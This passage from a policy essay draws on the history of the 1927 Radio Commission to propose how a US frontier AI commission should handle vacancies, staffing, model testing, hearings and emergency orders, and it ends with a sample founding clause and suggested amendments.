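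In research publicised by the Niskanen Center, senior civil servants were more satisfied, and less likely to want to leave, when political posts were vacant. This is consistent with the other studies, because an agency can be a pleasant place to work and still put off big decisions. O'Connell, in a guide for the Center for Effective Government, concludes that temporary leaders generally harm performance and accountability but sometimes bring needed expertise or lead to a better nominee.

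The simplest remedy for vacancies is to let members stay after their terms end until successors arrive. But this gives the president and the Senate less reason to fill the seats, and a member whose term has expired may make overly cautious decisions to avoid being replaced. Limiting the extra time to one year would reduce both problems. The act could also require the agency to name a senior employee in advance to run daily work if the chairmanship is vacant.

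It is harder to decide what a tie vote should mean for AI than for radio. A radio station usually stayed where it was while the commission decided. A tie caused by an empty seat may help an AI developer if models can be released unless the agency objects, but it may block a harmless product if developers need approval first. Congress should choose between these results in advance, because the party that benefits will oppose any change later.

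None of this would have stopped the White House from removing Collin Burns from CAISI after four days. A 2022 draft of *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* usefully distinguishes vacancies from turnover. Rules for empty seats can keep an agency running after a dismissal, but they cannot prevent further dismissals.

### Borrowed specialists and a handover date

Borrowed engineers designed the reallocation of November 1928, and many of its main authors left within a few months. An AI agency should borrow specialists at the start if it needs them, but the law should set a date by which the agency's own employees fill the senior technical posts.

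If the agency has not found anyone good by that date, it will have to leave a post empty or hire somebody weaker. Permanent employees may also fall behind, since a researcher who left an AI company five years ago may know little about how it trains its current models. Radio engineers' knowledge lasted longer because the physics of interference did not change.

So the agency should always have some borrowed specialists, serving in rotation, and hire its own people to run the testing programme and keep its records. It could require a borrowed specialist in a senior post to work alongside a permanent successor for three months before leaving. It would also need permission to pay above the normal government scale, since a deadline alone would not attract candidates.

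There is little direct evidence on how quickly an agency could do this. The vacancy studies cover leaders who need Senate confirmation, so they cannot show how many evaluators an agency can lose before its tests suffer. The commission built its engineering division within a year of getting the money, but a modern agency would have to compete with much richer employers.

An AI agency would also borrow its specialists from different employers. Most of the commission's borrowed engineers came from the Bureau of Standards and the armed forces, but many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that develop them. A specialist on loan from an AI company should not test that company's models or its competitors' models, which would rule out much of the work the agency needed the specialist to do. Universities and non-profit research groups are safer lenders, although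 their staff may have less experience with the largest models.

### Inspectors inside the agency or in another department

The Commerce Department's inspectors gave the commission a field force it could not have afforded in 1927, but the commission could not decide how the inspectors spent their time until they transferred to it in 1932. A new AI agency could likewise begin with CAISI's evaluators. It should have the right to set their priorities from the first day, and the law should set a date for their transfer or for Congress to decide on it.

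There is a case for keeping the testers separate permanently. Developers may show more to people who cannot punish them, and CAISI has already gained access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. A separate laboratory could also publish results that embarrass the regulator. If one agency both tests a model and decides what to do about it, its leaders may be tempted to order tests that support a decision they have already made.

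These are good reasons to protect the testers' independence, but they can be independent inside the same agency. The head of testing could have a fixed term and a legal right to send results to Congress without the commissioners' approval. Leaving the testers in another department does not guarantee their independence. In 1927 the radio testers depended on a Commerce Secretary who wanted to be president, and in 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

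For AI, evaluators' access to models matters more than which department they belong to. A radio inspector in Grand Island, Nebraska, could measure a distant station's frequency without asking its owner. An AI evaluator can test a public model from outside, but may learn little about what the model could do without its safeguards. Unless the law requires developers to provide an unrestricted version before release, moving the evaluators will achieve much less than the 1932 transfer did.

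### Lawyers before the first contested decision

The commission began with one borrowed lawyer and later lost important cases because it had changed stations' licences without first giving the owners a hearing. An AI agency should appoint a general counsel and publish its hearing procedure before it issues any order to a developer.

This would take time, and a dangerous model could cause harm in the meantime. The agency therefore needs the power to issue short emergency orders, perhaps for 30 days, and to hold the hearing while the order is in force. In 1930 the commission tried to move stations before giving them a hearing, and it lost in court. But it was making a long-planned improvement and could have held the hearings first. A court would probably be more willing to accept an emergency order if Congress had expressly allowed such orders and the agency had test results showing an immediate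 danger.

Hiring lawyers first could also make the agency timid. Lawyers are likely to notice every way a decision might fail in court, and fear of lawsuits had already made the commissioners of 1927 cautious. But with a good lawyer and a few early test cases, the commissioners might have learned before 1929 that the courts would usually support them after a hearing.

The commission also won some easy victories over small owners who could not afford to fight. Frontier developers can afford to, so most important orders would end up in court. The agency's evidence might include company secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, so the hearing rules should explain how the company can challenge this material without making it public.

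A temporary court order in favour of an AI company would also matter more than it did in radio. General Electric's WGY kept its evening hours while its case continued, but the commission could still have taken them away afterwards. If a developer released a model's weights under a similar order, the agency could not recall them even if it won the case. Congress could require judges to hear these cases within days.

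### Quotas and other distributive rules

The Davis Amendment gave the South a larger share of radio, but its quotas later prevented the commission from adding stations where there was room for them. This supports stating the aim of a distributive rule in the statute and letting the agency work out the formula.

Members from the South could fairly object that the Radio Act's general promise of equitable service had already failed them. A small AI company, or a state without a large technology industry, might be just as skeptical of a vague promise of fairness.

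A formula that the agency must publish and revise on a set date would partly answer this objection. Outsiders could check whether the agency followed the formula and challenge the agency if it did not. The formula would also be easier to change than an act of Congress like the one that kept the regional quotas in place for eight years.

An AI agency would have to divide limited testing staff, and perhaps research grants or computing time, as the radio commission divided frequencies. Congress might be tempted to require equal spending in each region, or the same number of tests for every company. Equal testing would waste effort on companies whose models posed little risk. A revenue threshold like the one in the draft Great American AI Act has a similar problem, because a company below it could one day train a model as dangerous as a larger company's.

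The Radio Act also required each commissioner to live in a different zone. This had some value for radio, because reception varied by place and the commissioners toured their regions. But AI specialists are concentrated in a few cities. If Congress copied the rule for an AI agency, only one member could come from the region that includes San Francisco, however many good candidates lived there.

### A sample founding clause

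The following clause is invented. It adapts the arrangements of 1927 to AI, including the regional rule that Congress made stricter in 1928.

> (a) Congress creates a Frontier AI Commission. The President shall appoint its five members, each from a different region, with the Senate's consent. (b) The Commission may hire staff once Congress provides money for them. (c) The Secretary of Commerce shall test frontier models and report violations to the Commission. (d) The Commission may order a developer to delay or change a model when the public interest requires it. (e) The Commission shall divide its tests and grants equally among the regions. (f) One year after the Commission's first meeting, its powers shall pass to the Secretary of Commerce.

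These words would have to change:

| Part | Words to remove | Words to put in their place |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "each from a different region" | "at least two with experience of testing AI systems. Members may stay for up to a year after their terms end, until successors take office. Three members form a quorum. After a tied vote, existing orders remain in force." |
| (b) | "for whom Congress later provides money" | "it needs. Congress appropriates $100 million for this purpose, available for three years. After 18 months, only the Commission's own employees may hold its senior technical posts." |
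| (c) | "The Secretary of Commerce shall test frontier models" | "Developers shall give the Commission access to frontier models before release, including versions without safeguards. The Secretary's staff shall test them as the Commission directs, and shall transfer to the Commission within three years" |
| (d) | "when the public interest requires it" | "if tests show a serious danger to the public, after notice and a hearing. In an emergency the order may come first, for up to 30 days. The Commission shall appoint a general counsel and publish its hearing rules before it issues any order." |
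| (e) | "equally among the regions" | "according to risk and public benefit, under a formula that it publishes and revises every two years" |
| (f) | "its powers shall pass to the Secretary of Commerce" and "One year" | "an outside panel shall report to Congress on whether to change them" and "Four years". Add: "The Commission's technical rules expire after two years unless it readopts them." |

The $100 million figure is Representative Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI will need each year. Spread over three years, it would pay for a start and leave Congress to provide the rest. The other numbers are guesses that a committee could reasonably change. The words on access in part (c) have no equivalent in the Radio Act, and developers would probably resist them more than any other part.

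Part (d) needs the most care. "Serious danger" is narrower than "public interest", but a court would still have to decide what it meant. Congress could list particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A list would be clearer, but it could leave out a danger nobody foresaw when the bill passed. The bill could let the Commission add to the list for a year at a time, giving Congress a chance to accept or reject each addition.

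If the sponsors could get the votes only by making the Commission temporary, they could put an expiry date in part (f) and keep the other changes. Five or six years would give the Commission time to hire staff and courts time to review its first decisions. The period should begin at the Commission's first meeting, as it did in 1927, so that delays in the Senate do not shorten it. The clause should also keep existing rules and orders in force if the date passes while Congress is still debating renewal, since Congress missed its own deadline by twelve days in 1928.
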